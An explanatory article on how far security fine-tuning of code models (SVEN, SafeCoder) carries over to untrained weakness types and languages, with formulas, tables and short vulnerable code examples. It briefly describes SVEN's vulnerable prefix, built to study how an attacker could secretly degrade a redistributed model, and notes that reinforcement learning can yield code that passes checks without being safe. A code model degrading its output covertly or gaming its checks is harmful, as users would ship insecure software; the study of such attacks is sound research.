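# How far security fine-tuning of code models carries over to new weakness types, programming languages and real tasks

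## What security fine-tuning trains and what counts as unseen

Security fine-tuning further trains a code model, or a small add-on to it, to write programs with fewer vulnerabilities. A code model is a large language model that generates program text from a prompt, such as a comment describing a function or the opening lines of a file. The set of security examples is fairly small, with fewer than 2,000 in several of the best-known studies, and covers only some kinds of flaw and some programming languages. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tested the fine-tuned models on flaws, languages and tasks outside the examples, and their results disagree.

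### Why code models write vulnerable code

A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word fragment or symbol) in large amounts of text and code. Much public code is unsafe, and the prediction objective does not distinguish safe patterns from dangerous ones. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) give this explanation in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* for the flaws they found in six open models. They add that instruction tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow requests, has mostly neglected code security. The instruction-tuned models in their comparison wrote secure code only about 60% of the time.

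That 60% was measured on test scenarios, which are short prompts, usually one function to complete, that researchers write so that a particular weakness can arise. The figure is useful for comparing models but is weak evidence of how much everyday code is safe.

Vulnerable code also tends to work, so a model can write it and a user can accept it without an obvious sign of a problem. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer), for a function that welcomes a user by name on a web page. The greeting was correct, but the function put the name into the page unaltered, so an attacker could supply a script instead of a name. When told to write secure code, the model reasoned about security but only stripped the spaces from the name, which does not prevent the attack.

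### Weakness types and training pairs

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of numbered types of software and hardware flaw. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command by pasting in text from a user, and the text can change what the command does. A vulnerability is one occurrence of such a flaw in a particular program. Researchers use CWE numbers to label training examples, to pick test scenarios and, more problematically, to decide which flaws a model has not trained on.

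Much of the training data consists of pairs, the same function before and after a security fix. Public code repositories are a natural source, since developers record each fix as a separate change. He and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Python function that generates a key for RSA, a public-key encryption method whose strength depends on the length of the key. The two versions differ in one number:

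```
key = RSA.generate(bits=1024)   # before the fix
key = RSA.generate(bits=2048)   # after the fix
```

The recommended minimum for an RSA key is 2048 bits, so the version that generates a shorter key is a case of CWE-326, inadequate encryption strength. Both versions run and return a key, so a test that checks only for a key will pass either one. The instruction for the pair asks only for a Python function that generates an RSA key. GPT-4 wrote this instruction from the two programs and was told to leave out any security feature, because mentioning key length would reveal the secure choice.

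Few pairs differ by so little. In He and colleagues' data, the changes take up about 9% of a program's tokens on average. Some fixes add code instead of altering a value. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) gives an example in which a function turns stored text into a web page. The fix adds a single call that escapes the text, so that a browser displays any script in it instead of running it.

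### Three kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies both the prompt and the desired answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more likely. For an instruction $i$ and a target program with tokens $o_1, \dots, o_n$, the optimiser usually minimises the loss $-\sum_t \log P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)$, which is large when the model gives the right tokens a low probability. Security work often multiplies each term by a mask $m_t$, equal to 1 for tokens that the fix changed and 0 for all others. In the RSA pair, only the key length then contributes to the loss. The developer can update every weight or, to save computing power, train a small set of extra parameters. For a reasoning model, the target can include the reasoning as well as the program.

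A learned prefix is a short sequence of numerical vectors that the developer trains while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The vectors go ahead of the prompt as part of the model's internal state and influence every later step of generation. The prefix works rather like a written instruction, except that optimisation sets the numbers directly and they don't correspond to words. The prefixes that He and Vechev trained had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model, and a user can attach or remove one at will. In their tests, an ordinary comment saying that the following code is secure had no such effect.

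In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts without a ready-made answer, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The check can require code to be both working and secure. However, training cannot reward the model for avoiding flaws that the check misses, and the model may find programs that pass the check without being safe. The method is also resource-intensive. Wang and colleagues contrast their own supervised training on about 1,300 examples with PurpCode, a 2025 system by Liu and colleagues that applied reinforcement learning to 78,000 samples. Wang and colleagues are promoting a competing method, but the difference in scale is not in doubt.

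### Measuring security and function

The early studies report a security rate, the share of generated programs in which a checker finds no target weakness, whether or not the programs do their task. He and Vechev sampled 25 completions for each scenario and discarded duplicates and programs that did not compile. They checked the rest with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser, which looks for flaws in code without running it, using a query for the one weakness that the scenario targets. A function that is supposed to query a database but never contacts it would count as secure, because it cannot contain SQL injection.

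Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, objected that this gives a false sense of security, and proposed two measures that also account for whether the code works. The secure-pass rate is the percentage of all generated programs that both work and are secure. The secure share of working code is the percentage of working programs that are secure. The secure-pass rate therefore equals the share of programs that work multiplied by the secure share of working code. Other papers use different names for these measures; Wang and colleagues call them FuncSec and SecRatio.

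An invented example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose two models each write 100 programs, all of which compile.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 80 | 50 |
| Programs that work and are secure | 60 | 48 |
| Secure-pass rate | 60% | 48% |
| Secure share of working code | 75% | 96% |
| Security rate, if no broken program contains the weakness | 80% | 98% |

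Model A is the better choice for someone who wants a usable program on the first attempt. Model B is perhaps better for someone who tests every program and throws away the failures, because one in 25 of B's working programs carries the flaw, compared with one in four of A's. If security fine-tuning turned A into B, a paper that gave only the security rate or only the secure share would report a large improvement, although the number of good programs had fallen by a fifth. The secure share is also calculated on a different set of working programs for each model, so a model that fails the harder tasks is scored on the easier ones.

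The distortion is also large in practice. Fu and colleagues measured a security rate of 71.91% and a secure-pass rate of 29.14% for the same model with a security prefix.

It also matters how researchers decide that a program is secure. Static analysers make mistakes. He and Vechev found errors in two of CodeQL's official queries, one that missed a flaw and one that raised a false alarm. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead tests programs by running them. The benchmark covers 119 tasks, 31 CWEs and five languages by the count in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), and each task comes with a test of the intended behaviour and an attack designed to trigger the weakness. Such attacks give firmer evidence than pattern matching. But a program that passes a test suite may be wrong on inputs that the suite leaves out, so *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* calls passing code "functionally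 plausible" rather than correct.

### What "unseen" can mean

A weakness type counts as unseen when the security fine-tuning data contain no example of it, even though the model almost certainly saw many correct and incorrect versions of the same code in pretraining. Transfer is improvement on kinds of cases absent from the fine-tuning data. It means that fine-tuning changed the model's behavior beyond the cases covered by its examples, not that the model solved a problem it had never seen.

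The mildest change is a new prompt for a trained weakness. He and Vechev made small changes to a scenario for SQL injection, one of the trained weaknesses. They replaced "remove" with "delete", introduced misspellings and switched the database library. The hardened model kept a security rate of 100% throughout. This rules out that the model had only memorised exact prompts, but little else, because the flaw and its fix stayed the same.

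A CWE number that is missing from the training data may not represent a new type of weakness, because the CWE catalogue is a hierarchy. Its broadest entries are Pillars, followed by Classes, Bases and Variants in order of increasing detail. MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, lists *CWE-119* as a Class that covers reading or writing outside the bounds of a memory buffer. Its children include CWE-125 (out-of-bounds reads) and CWE-787 (out-of-bounds writes). A model trained on both children has in effect trained on CWE-119, because every out-of-bounds read or write is also a case of CWE-119.

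A weakness type can be missing from the training set by number and still need the same fix as a type that is in it. In one of the first experiments, He and Vechev trained on CWE-125 and CWE-787 and counted CWE-119 as unseen. But in one of their CWE-119 scenarios the task is to index a fixed array, and in a CWE-125 scenario it is to index an array with a bounds check, so the same comparison repairs both.

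Weaknesses linked in the CWE catalogue may still need different fixes. MITRE records that out-of-bounds access can follow from CWE-20, improper input validation. But the CWE-20 scenarios in He and Vechev's tests require a Python function to check a web address before redirecting a visitor to it, and knowing how to handle buffers safely would not help there. The code that fixes a weakness is therefore a much better guide to how new a test is than the CWE number.

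A new family of weaknesses is a harder test. In the injection family, untrusted text ends up inside a command, a query or a web page, and the usual repair is to escape the text or pass it separately. In the memory-safety family, a program mishandles memory, and the repair is a bounds check or a check that a pointer is valid. CWEs are so often related that a clean split is difficult to construct, so Wang and colleagues sorted the types by hand, then trained on one family and tested on the other. The families also have imprecise boundaries. MITRE notes that "memory safety" is not a formal term and that practitioners probably disagree about which weaknesses it includes.

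The effect of changing the programming language is difficult to isolate because some weaknesses occur only in particular languages. SQL injection can occur in Python, C, C++, JavaScript or Go whenever a program queries a database, though the safe library call has a different name in each. But according to MITRE, Java and Perl manage their own memory and are not subject to buffer overflows. A model trained on Python and tested on C is therefore tested on new weaknesses as well as new syntax, and a single average over the C tasks cannot separate the two effects.

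The form of the task can change too. Nearly all security training data consist of short, self-contained functions. In a repository-level task, the model adds code to an existing project, and the right code depends on other files. For example, the project may already have its own function for cleaning user input, which the new code should call. A coding agent also reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. Even if the model trained on a weakness many times, the information needed to avoid it is no longer in the prompt.

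### Specific fixes or a habit of care

Security fine-tuning could teach a model specific fixes, such as using 2048 bits when generating an RSA key or calling the escaping function before putting a user's text into a page. It could instead teach a general habit of care, something like considering where an input comes from and what an attacker could do with it before settling on the code. Either would make the secure versions in the training pairs more likely, so only tests outside the training set can distinguish the two explanations.

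If training teaches specific fixes, a model should improve on reworded prompts and on closely related weaknesses, such as CWE-119 after training on CWE-125, but improve little or not at all on weakness families that need different fixes. If training teaches a general habit of writing secure code, the model should improve somewhat even when the required fix resembles nothing in the training data.

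Some improvements on weakness types absent from the training data may still come from related patterns in that data. He and Vechev found that their hardened model more often chose `safe_load`, the safer way to read a YAML file (a common format for settings), although their training data contained no call to that function and no example of the relevant weakness, CWE-502. The data did contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, and the researchers suggest that the model had probably picked up the prefix. A preference for such names carries over to new weakness types, but it would not help where the safe function has an ordinary name or where the code needs an added check rather than a different function.

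The habit hypothesis is more plausible for some models than for others, because a habit of considering security helps only if the model already knows what to do next. A rough test is to ask the model for secure code. When He and colleagues added a general request for secure code to the prompts of four instruction-tuned models from 2023, security rates rose by only 1.8 to 4.5 points; naming the exact weakness raised them by 2.7 to 7.7. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier benchmark work, report that more recent reasoning models can avoid vulnerabilities effectively when told to, although a bare reminder often makes them worse at producing code that works. Training such a model might only have to get it to use knowledge it already has, and a small set of examples could plausibly do that.

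This also makes a failed test harder to interpret. A model that looks carefully for attacks will still write a vulnerable XPath query (a search of an XML document) if it doesn't know how such queries can be exploited. A lack of improvement on an unseen weakness type could therefore mean that the model learned only specific fixes, or that it learned a general habit but lacks the knowledge to apply it.

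## SVEN: prefixes trained on nine weakness types, tested on seventeen others

He and Vechev made one of the first measurements of transfer in 2023. They trained a pair of prefixes, called SVEN, on nine weakness types and tested them on seventeen others whose CWE numbers did not occur in the training data. The security rate rose by 33.2 points on the nine trained types, 23.7 points on four of the untrained types, and 8.2 points on the remaining thirteen.

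### Two prefixes on one frozen model

SVEN has one prefix for secure code and one for vulnerable code, and each works with the same frozen model. The prefixes act through attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses stored vectors from earlier tokens to predict the next one. The store is normally empty before the prompt, but SVEN puts trained vectors there. They take up eight positions for CodeGen-2.7B, an open code model with 2.7 billion parameters.

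He and Vechev built the vulnerable prefix to find out how far an attacker could degrade a model without its users noticing, for instance by attaching such a prefix to an open model and redistributing it. The prefix is also a second way to measure transfer. If training had taught the prefixes a general difference between secure and insecure code, the vulnerable one should also make the model worse on unfamiliar weaknesses.

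The optimiser trains both prefixes together on a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{LM} + w_{CT}\,\mathcal{L}_{CT} + w_{KL}\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the masked prediction loss, which counts only the tokens that a fix changed. It teaches the secure prefix to produce the fixed code and the vulnerable prefix to produce the original. The term $\mathcal{L}_{CT}$ sets the two prefixes against each other on those same tokens:

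$$\mathcal{L}_{CT} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \frac{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c)}{P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, c) + P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \neg c)}$$

Here $x_t$ is a token of the training program, $h_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is the mask. The label $c$ marks the program as secure or vulnerable, and $\neg c$ is the opposite label. The loss falls as the token becomes more likely under the matching prefix relative to the opposite one. When a fix adds a call that escapes user input, training makes the model more likely to write that call with the secure prefix and less likely to write it with the vulnerable prefix.

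The term $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ applies to all the other tokens and penalises a prefix for changing the model's original predictions, which protects ordinary coding ability. It may also hinder transfer, because it trains the prefixes to change predictions only at the kinds of edits in the data.

SVEN's training data consist of 803 pairs of functions from security fixes on GitHub, which He and Vechev inspected by hand. SQL injection accounts for 408 of the 1,606 functions, and all 408 are in Python. Five types concern memory or arithmetic and appear only in C or C++: out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125), out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), null pointers (CWE-476), use of memory after its release (CWE-416) and integer overflow (CWE-190). The other three are operating-system command injection (CWE-78), cross-site scripting (CWE-79) and path traversal (CWE-22), in which a file name from a user leads outside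 the permitted folder. When He and Vechev trained instead on a set about 19 times larger that they had not inspected, the generated code was less secure and worked less often.

### Results on the trained types

CodeGen-2.7B wrote secure code 59.1% of the time across 18 scenarios, two for each trained type. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3% and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8%. These figures are unweighted averages of the scenario rates, which varied a good deal. The secure prefix raised the rate from zero to about half on one null-pointer scenario. It lowered the rate by 11.3 points on one use-after-release scenario, although the training data included 128 programs of that type. The vulnerable prefix had large effects on five of the nine types and little effect on use after release, out-of-bounds writes or integer overflow.

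The secure prefix reduced CodeGen-2.7B's first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems with unit tests, from 14.0% to 11.7%. He and Vechev judged the loss acceptable. But the HumanEval problems are separate from the security scenarios, so the score doesn't show whether the secure programs did what the prompts asked. Fu and colleagues later found that many programs written with such a prefix did not.

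He and Vechev's rewording test on SQL injection covered 16 altered versions of one scenario, adapted from an earlier evaluation of GitHub Copilot by Pearce and colleagues. The alterations included small changes of wording and library, a comment claiming that someone had already fixed the vulnerability, and a neighbouring function that ran a database command insecurely. The base model's security rate varied with these changes, but the rate with the secure prefix stayed at 100%. With the vulnerable prefix, the rate never exceeded 1.6%, even when a comment asked for the work to be done "in a secure manner".

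This is strong transfer within a weakness type, but SQL injection is a favourable case. It has more training examples than any other type, and the repair is almost always to pass the user's text to the database as a separate parameter.

### Results on the untrained types

He and Vechev took scenarios for weakness types outside the training data from two existing collections. Twelve scenarios covering four types came from the Copilot evaluation that also supplied the scenarios for the trained types. Another seventeen covering thirteen types came from SecurityEval, a dataset Siddiq and Santos published in 2022. He and Vechev kept the SecurityEval scenarios that CodeQL could check reliably and for which the models wrote plausible code.

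| Security rate, CodeGen-2.7B | Base model | Secure prefix | Vulnerable prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine trained types (18 scenarios) | 59.1% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Four untrained types, Copilot scenarios (12) | 53.4% | 77.1% | 44.7% |
| Thirteen untrained types, SecurityEval scenarios (17) | 49.1% | 57.3% | 44.8% |

The base model scored similarly in all three rows, so a lack of room to improve does not explain the smaller gains. The secure prefix cut the share of insecure programs by about four-fifths on the trained types, half on the Copilot scenarios and a sixth on the SecurityEval scenarios. The vulnerable prefix's effect carried over even less, lowering the security rate by 22.3 points on the trained types, 8.7 on the Copilot scenarios and 4.3 on the SecurityEval scenarios.

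Among the Copilot scenarios, the secure prefix brought large gains on six of the twelve:

- all three scenarios for CWE-502, unsafe loading of outside data;
- two of the three for CWE-798, passwords written into the source code;
- one of the three for CWE-119, the general buffer weakness, in which the model has to index a fixed array.

Five scenarios improved slightly or did not change. The last, labelled CWE-732 1-c, fell by 19.9 points. The task is to write a C program that saves a file with restricted access, and none of the nine trained types involves file permissions. He and Vechev write that the secure prefix does not reduce security on the untrained types where it fails to help, which is true of the averages but not of this scenario.

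In the SecurityEval set, the hardened model did clearly better than the base model on five of the seventeen scenarios: hashing a password (CWE-327), filtering a tag out of a web page (CWE-116), requesting a web address that depends on outside data (CWE-918), setting a password in a cookie (CWE-312) and parsing an XML document (CWE-611). It performed about as well as the base model on the other twelve, including a second CWE-918 scenario with the same one-line description as the one that improved.

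One of the CWE-798 gains shows what such an improvement can look like. The prompt asks for code that checks whether a user is a moderator, given a username and a password. He and Vechev print a completion from each model, which in condensed form do this:

```
# typical of the base model
return username == 'admin' and password == 'admin'

# more likely with the secure prefix
moderators = yaml.safe_load(open('/home/pi/mod.yaml'))
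return username in moderators and moderators[username] == password
```

Anyone who reads the first program's source code learns the password. The second program keeps the passwords in a separate file, which removes the weakness that the scenario targets. However, it works only if a list of moderators exists at that path, and it compares the passwords directly, so the file has to store them in plain text. Storing them this way is also a flaw, but the query for this scenario detects only credentials in the code.

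### Whether related weaknesses explain the gap

The Copilot scenarios might have gained more because their weaknesses are closer to the trained ones. In a rough check against the CWE catalogue, only CWE-119 of the four types in the Copilot set is closely related to the trained types, as the parent of two of them. Three of the twelve scenarios cover CWE-119, and the one that clearly gained is fixed in the same way as CWE-125.

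The SecurityEval set has at least as many relatives of the trained types. MITRE's general entry for injection, *CWE-74*, lists among its children cross-site scripting, which is a trained type, and code injection (CWE-94), which is not. It also lists CWE-20 and CWE-116, both untrained, as flaws that can lead to injection. XPath injection (CWE-643), also untrained, is one level further down in the same family. These four untrained types account for five of the seventeen scenarios, and only the CWE-116 scenario clearly improved.

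Close relatives of the training weakness types make up a quarter of the Copilot scenarios and slightly more of the SecurityEval ones, so they do not explain the gap between the two sets. Nine of the eleven clear gains were on types with no close relative in the training data.

XPath injection is the most surprising failure. MITRE's *CWE-643* describes it as similar to SQL injection and command injection, but targeting an XML document instead of a database. It recommends the same main repair, a query that takes the user's text as a separate parameter. The prefixes had been trained on hundreds of SQL programs with that repair, yet He and Vechev report no clear gain on XPath injection. The secure prefix seems to have learned the SQL library call rather than the principle behind it. One scenario isn't enough to tell, though, because CodeGen-2.7B may lack the knowledge needed to make the repair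 in XPath.

Two features of the tests probably contributed more to the gap than the similarity between the trained and tested weakness types did. All three CWE-502 scenarios ask the model to load an incoming YAML file, and the function `safe_load` fixes all three. The learned preference for `safe_` names alone can therefore raise the Copilot average by up to 25 points, depending on how often the base model already chose that function. The vulnerable prefix made the model worse on two of these scenarios, as would happen if that prefix had taught it to avoid such names. SecurityEval does not repeat any task that often.

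The origin of the prompts may also matter. The Copilot scenarios for untrained types came from the same collection as those for trained types, and He and Vechev had used a few from that collection while developing SVEN. A prefix tuned on one style of prompt might do better on similar prompts. He and Vechev did not test this, and the two averages don't show how large the effect would be.

He and Vechev think the missing gains are probably due to a lack of relevant behaviours in the training data. That explanation fits XPath, and it implies that SVEN learned particular fixes. It fits the gains on password hashing and hard-coded credentials less well, because none of the nine trained types covers either. Those gains could have come from a weak general tendency to write safer code, or the training functions may have contained useful patterns unrelated to their labelled flaw, as they did with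 the `safe_` names. A strong general tendency seems unlikely, because twelve of the seventeen SecurityEval scenarios showed little or no change.

The evidence is thin in other ways. The two tests of untrained types used one model and 29 short scenarios, each judged by one CodeQL query. He and Vechev repeated every experiment ten times and gave confidence intervals, but the repeats measure only the randomness of sampling from the model and don't show how results would vary with different scenarios. Because they discarded duplicates, some rates rest on very few programs. In one scenario for out-of-bounds reads, 25 completions from the hardened model contained fewer than five distinct valid programs on average. The security rate also ignores whether the code works, so some of the gain on untrained types may be unusable code. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DeepGuard*, reran the twelve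 Copilot scenarios on newer models, counting only working programs, and found SVEN noticeably weaker on some of them.

As a remedy, He and Vechev proposed a training set that covers more security-related behaviours and languages other than Python, C and C++. They suggested collecting it with static analysers, or by asking users of code-completion services to submit insecure completions and their fixes.

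## SafeCoder: broader training data and no clear gain on untrained types

He and Vechev had blamed SVEN's missing gains on a lack of relevant training data. In 2024, He and colleagues tested that idea with SafeCoder, a method that trains on more weakness types and more languages. On the types in the new training set, models wrote secure code about 90% of the time, up from about 60%. On ten types outside it, the average rate of secure code across four models rose by only 1.6 points. He and colleagues concluded that SafeCoder "does not achieve strong generalization across different CWEs". Two years later, Wang and colleagues cited them for the view that no earlier method had achieved this, but reported that their own method did.

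### The data and the joint training

SafeCoder's new training examples come from public GitHub projects. Jingxuan He and colleagues started with more than 145 million commits (recorded code changes). They searched the commit messages for keywords linked to each weakness type and discarded large changes, which left about 150,000 commits. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these, and in 1,211 cases it reported a flaw before the change and none after it. They then thinned out two over-represented types and removed a few wrong labels, leaving 465 before-and-after pairs covering 23 CWEs. Adding SVEN's 803 pairs gives 1,268 pairs covering 25 CWEs and six languages: Python, C/C++ (counted as one), JavaScript, Ruby, Go and Java.

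The new training pairs cover weakness types unevenly, with 76 for cross-site scripting and only one for file permissions (CWE-732). CodeQL both selects these pairs and scores the tests, so a kind of flaw that it misses is left out of the new pairs and also goes undetected in the tests.

SVEN adds security to a finished model, whereas SafeCoder adds it during instruction tuning. The optimiser draws examples at random from a mixture of the security pairs and a much larger set of ordinary instructions, about 33,000 coding tasks for the code models and 18,000 chatbot conversations for the general-purpose ones. An ordinary example gets the ordinary loss. A security pair gets two masked losses, one that makes the fixed code more likely and one that penalises the vulnerable code:

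$$\mathcal{L}^{vul} = -\sum_t m_t \log\left(1 - P(o_t \mid o_{<t}, i)\right)$$

Here the $o_t$ are the tokens of the vulnerable program, and the loss grows as the model gives them higher probability. In the RSA pair, training on this loss lowers the probability of 1024.

Unlike SVEN, SafeCoder has no penalty for changing the model's other predictions and relies on the ordinary examples to protect general ability. If that penalty had been the main obstacle to SVEN's transfer, SafeCoder should have transferred better.

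### Results on the trained types

He and colleagues tested six open models with one to seven billion parameters on 60 scenarios. Eighteen came from SVEN's main test, and the team adapted the other 42 from examples in CodeQL's repository, with at least one for every combination of weakness type and language in the new data.

Security rates were 55.5% to 67.1% for the pretrained models, 59.2% to 69.9% after ordinary instruction tuning, and 89.2% to 93.0% with SafeCoder. First-attempt success on HumanEval was only 0.9 to 2.7 points lower with SafeCoder than with ordinary instruction tuning alone. As with SVEN, though, nobody checked whether the programs in the security scenarios worked correctly.

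SafeCoder also did far worse than its average in some scenarios. After SafeCoder training, StarCoder-1B, a small code model, wrote only secure programs in 42 of the 60 scenarios. But the share of its programs that were secure fell from 97% with ordinary tuning to 3% for hashing a password in Python, and from 81% to 5% for querying a database in Go. Both weakness types were in the training data, with 23 Python examples of the first and eight Go examples of the second. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) found similarly uneven results in a later comparison, where SafeCoder eliminated SQL injection but sometimes made other weaknesses more frequent.

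### Results on the untrained types

For the transfer test, He and colleagues started from the 17 types that SVEN had not trained on. The new data covered seven of them, which left ten types and 15 scenarios, all in Python.

| Untrained type | Task in the scenarios | Scenarios | Clear gain with SVEN's secure prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, improper input validation | Check a web address and redirect to it | 2 | 0 |
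| CWE-94, code injection | Execute code with external data | 1 | 0 |
| CWE-117, unsafe log entries | Log external data | 1 | 0 |
| CWE-209, sensitive data in error messages | Obtain the stack trace of an exception | 1 | 0 |
| CWE-215, sensitive data in debugging code | Run a web application | 1 | 0 |
| CWE-312, unencrypted sensitive data | Set a password in a cookie | 1 | 1 |
| CWE-643, XPath injection | Run an XPath query | 1 | 0 |
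| CWE-777, regular-expression injection | Use a search pattern from outside | 2 | 0 |
| CWE-798, hard-coded credentials | Check for a moderator (2), connect to a database (1) | 3 | 2 |
| CWE-918, server-side request forgery | Request a web address that depends on external data | 2 | 1 |

He and colleagues ran these scenarios on four of the six models. They compared each model after ordinary instruction tuning with the same model tuned with the security pairs mixed into the data. The last column gives the gain from the same comparison on the 60 trained-type scenarios.

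| Security rate, untrained types | Without SafeCoder | With SafeCoder | Change | Change on trained types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 | +29.2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 | +24.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 | +21.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 | +26.5 |
| Mean | 57.9% | 59.5% | +1.6 | +25.3 |

Mistral-7B is the exception, and without it the mean change is −1.1 points. Its gain of 9.7 points may be real, but one or two scenarios could account for it. Each of the 15 scenarios counts for 6.7 points, so the average would rise by about that much if one scenario went from never secure to always secure and another went halfway. Jumps of that size are common in these tests. On the trained types, SafeCoder took StarCoder-1B from 0% to 99% or 100% in thirteen scenarios. He and colleagues give only averages for the untrained types, with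 no confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether Mistral-7B improved a little in many scenarios or a lot in one or two.

It's also possible that Mistral-7B started with more security knowledge and needed less prompting to use it. It was the only general-purpose model of its size in this test, so the results can't distinguish that explanation from luck.

*Secure-Instruct* (Li, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) later re-tested the released SafeCoder versions of CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B on 93 scenarios covering 44 CWEs, at least 19 of which SafeCoder had not trained on. Mistral-7B's score rose from 51.5% to 60.4%, and CodeLlama-7B's from 47.6% to 60.6%. These scores mix trained and untrained types, so they are only a weak check on transfer. The gains are also measured from the pretrained models. In He and colleagues' tests, ordinary instruction tuning alone had raised the security rate of these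 two models by 7.6 and 9.6 points, so much of the improvement may have nothing to do with the security pairs.

### What the added data contributed

He and colleagues also trained two models with SafeCoder's method on SVEN's data alone, without the 465 new pairs. This is a second test of transfer, because half of the 60 scenarios then target weakness types missing from the training data. StarCoder-1B reached 74.1%, compared with 92.1% on the full data, and Phi-2 reached 69.2%, compared with 90.9%. Phi-2 had scored 69.9% with no security pairs, so SVEN's data did not raise its average.

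No other change to the method lowered scores as much. Removing the masks lowered both models' scores by 11 to 12 points, and removing the penalty on vulnerable code lowered them by 5 and 12 points.

He and colleagues attribute the shortfall to weakness types that SVEN's data did not cover. The table below averages their per-scenario scores for StarCoder-1B in three groups. Averaging all 60 scenarios the same way gives results about a point lower than the published figures, so small differences mean little.

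| StarCoder-1B, mean security rate | Ordinary tuning only | With SVEN's pairs | With all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's types, in Python or C (18 scenarios) | 72% | 89% | 96% |
| SVEN's types, in other languages (12) | 33% | 63% | 92% |
| Types that SVEN's data lack (30) | 67% | 68% | 87% |

Training on 803 pairs of security fixes changed the average by about one point on weakness types missing from SVEN's data. He and colleagues reported that more than half of the total shortfall is in this group. About a third involves familiar types in unfamiliar languages.

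The flat result is partly a ceiling effect, since 17 of the 30 scenarios were already at 96% or more after ordinary tuning. But seven were at zero. With SVEN's pairs, six of those stayed there and the seventh reached 1.1%. With all the pairs, five of the seven reached 99% or 100%. Two of those five concern CWE-295, a failure to check the certificate or key that identifies a server, for which the new data contain only one Python example and two Go examples.

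A few relevant examples therefore helped where hundreds of irrelevant ones had not. This is hard to reconcile with the model having learned to be careful in general, which should have improved at least some of the seven scenarios. However, most of those scenarios were in languages missing from SVEN's data, so the language was new as well as the weakness type. Restricting the comparison to the 14 scenarios in Python or C removes that problem and gives a similar result, a rise from 83% to 84%, though there was less room to improve.

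SVEN's pairs raised the rate on one scenario in this group, the fixed-array scenario for CWE-119, from 57% to 79%. This gain is explained by the training data, which covered the closely related CWE-125.

### Repeating examples by type and language

Some weakness types had only one or two examples, so He and colleagues oversampled the rare ones. They treated each combination of CWE and language as a separate class and duplicated examples at random until every class had at least $k$, which they set to 20 for code models. Each example in a class of two would then appear about ten times.

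The SafeCoder paper tested several values of $k$ on StarCoder-1B, with five training runs for each. Increasing $k$ to about 20 raised the security rate on the trained types and made it vary less between runs, but the benefit levelled off beyond that.

Repeating examples helped even though duplicates contain no new information, which suggests that a model needs enough training on each combination of weakness and language. If a Python example of SQL injection taught a model to avoid the flaw in Go, or if any security example taught general caution, how often each class appears should matter less. This evidence is indirect, because oversampling also raises the overall share of security examples, and that alone could have improved the scores. Repeating all the security pairs equally often, to the same total, would have separated the two effects.

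### Why SVEN showed more transfer

SVEN had improved on untrained types with a smaller and less varied training set than SafeCoder's. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differ in several ways, and the published scores show that at least two of these differences matter.

SafeCoder was tested on a harder set of untrained scenarios than SVEN. SVEN's secure prefix had brought a clear gain in 11 of its 29 untrained scenarios, but seven of those belong to types that He and colleagues then added to the training data. The seven include the three YAML scenarios that a model can solve by preferring `safe_` names. SVEN had a clear gain in only four of the 15 scenarios that remained. Even if SafeCoder had transferred exactly as SVEN did, its average on these 15 would probably have risen less than SVEN's did on all 29.

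The baselines also differ. He and Vechev compared SVEN with the pretrained CodeGen-2.7B, while He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with models that had already had ordinary instruction tuning. The choice of baseline can change the result a lot. Ten of the scenarios in the test with SVEN's pairs alone have the same labels and task descriptions as scenarios in SVEN's untrained test. On those ten, StarCoder-1B averages 49% when pretrained, 88% after ordinary instruction tuning, and 90% when SVEN's pairs are added. Comparing only the 49% and the 90% would suggest a large transfer effect, but nearly all of the gain came from data with no security purpose.

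SVEN's prefix had clearly helped on five of these ten scenarios. On four of them, three that load YAML and one that hashes a password, ordinary tuning alone raised StarCoder-1B from around 30% to between 97% and 100%. On the fifth, the array scenario, ordinary tuning left room for improvement, and SVEN's pairs helped again.

This suggests that further training on decent code would also have brought many of SVEN's gains, though the gains are still real, since SVEN's prefixes had no ordinary instruction data to learn from. That explanation rests on one small model, and He and colleagues give no pretrained scores for the 15 untrained scenarios, so nobody can repeat the calculation there.

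The choice of models could also matter. CodeGen-2.7B may have had more unused security knowledge than the four models in SafeCoder's test, or more room to improve, but neither paper reports results for its own models on the other's transfer test. He and colleagues compared SafeCoder with SVEN only on weakness types covered in training.

Later work makes it less likely that SVEN's partial gain on untrained types depended on its use of prefixes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, used 710 of SVEN's pairs to edit small parts of the weights of six open models, then ran the same 29 untrained scenarios. Most of the editing methods kept part of their gain on the untrained types, much as SVEN had. Sun and colleagues also compared their results with the unedited models and counted the YAML scenarios as unseen.

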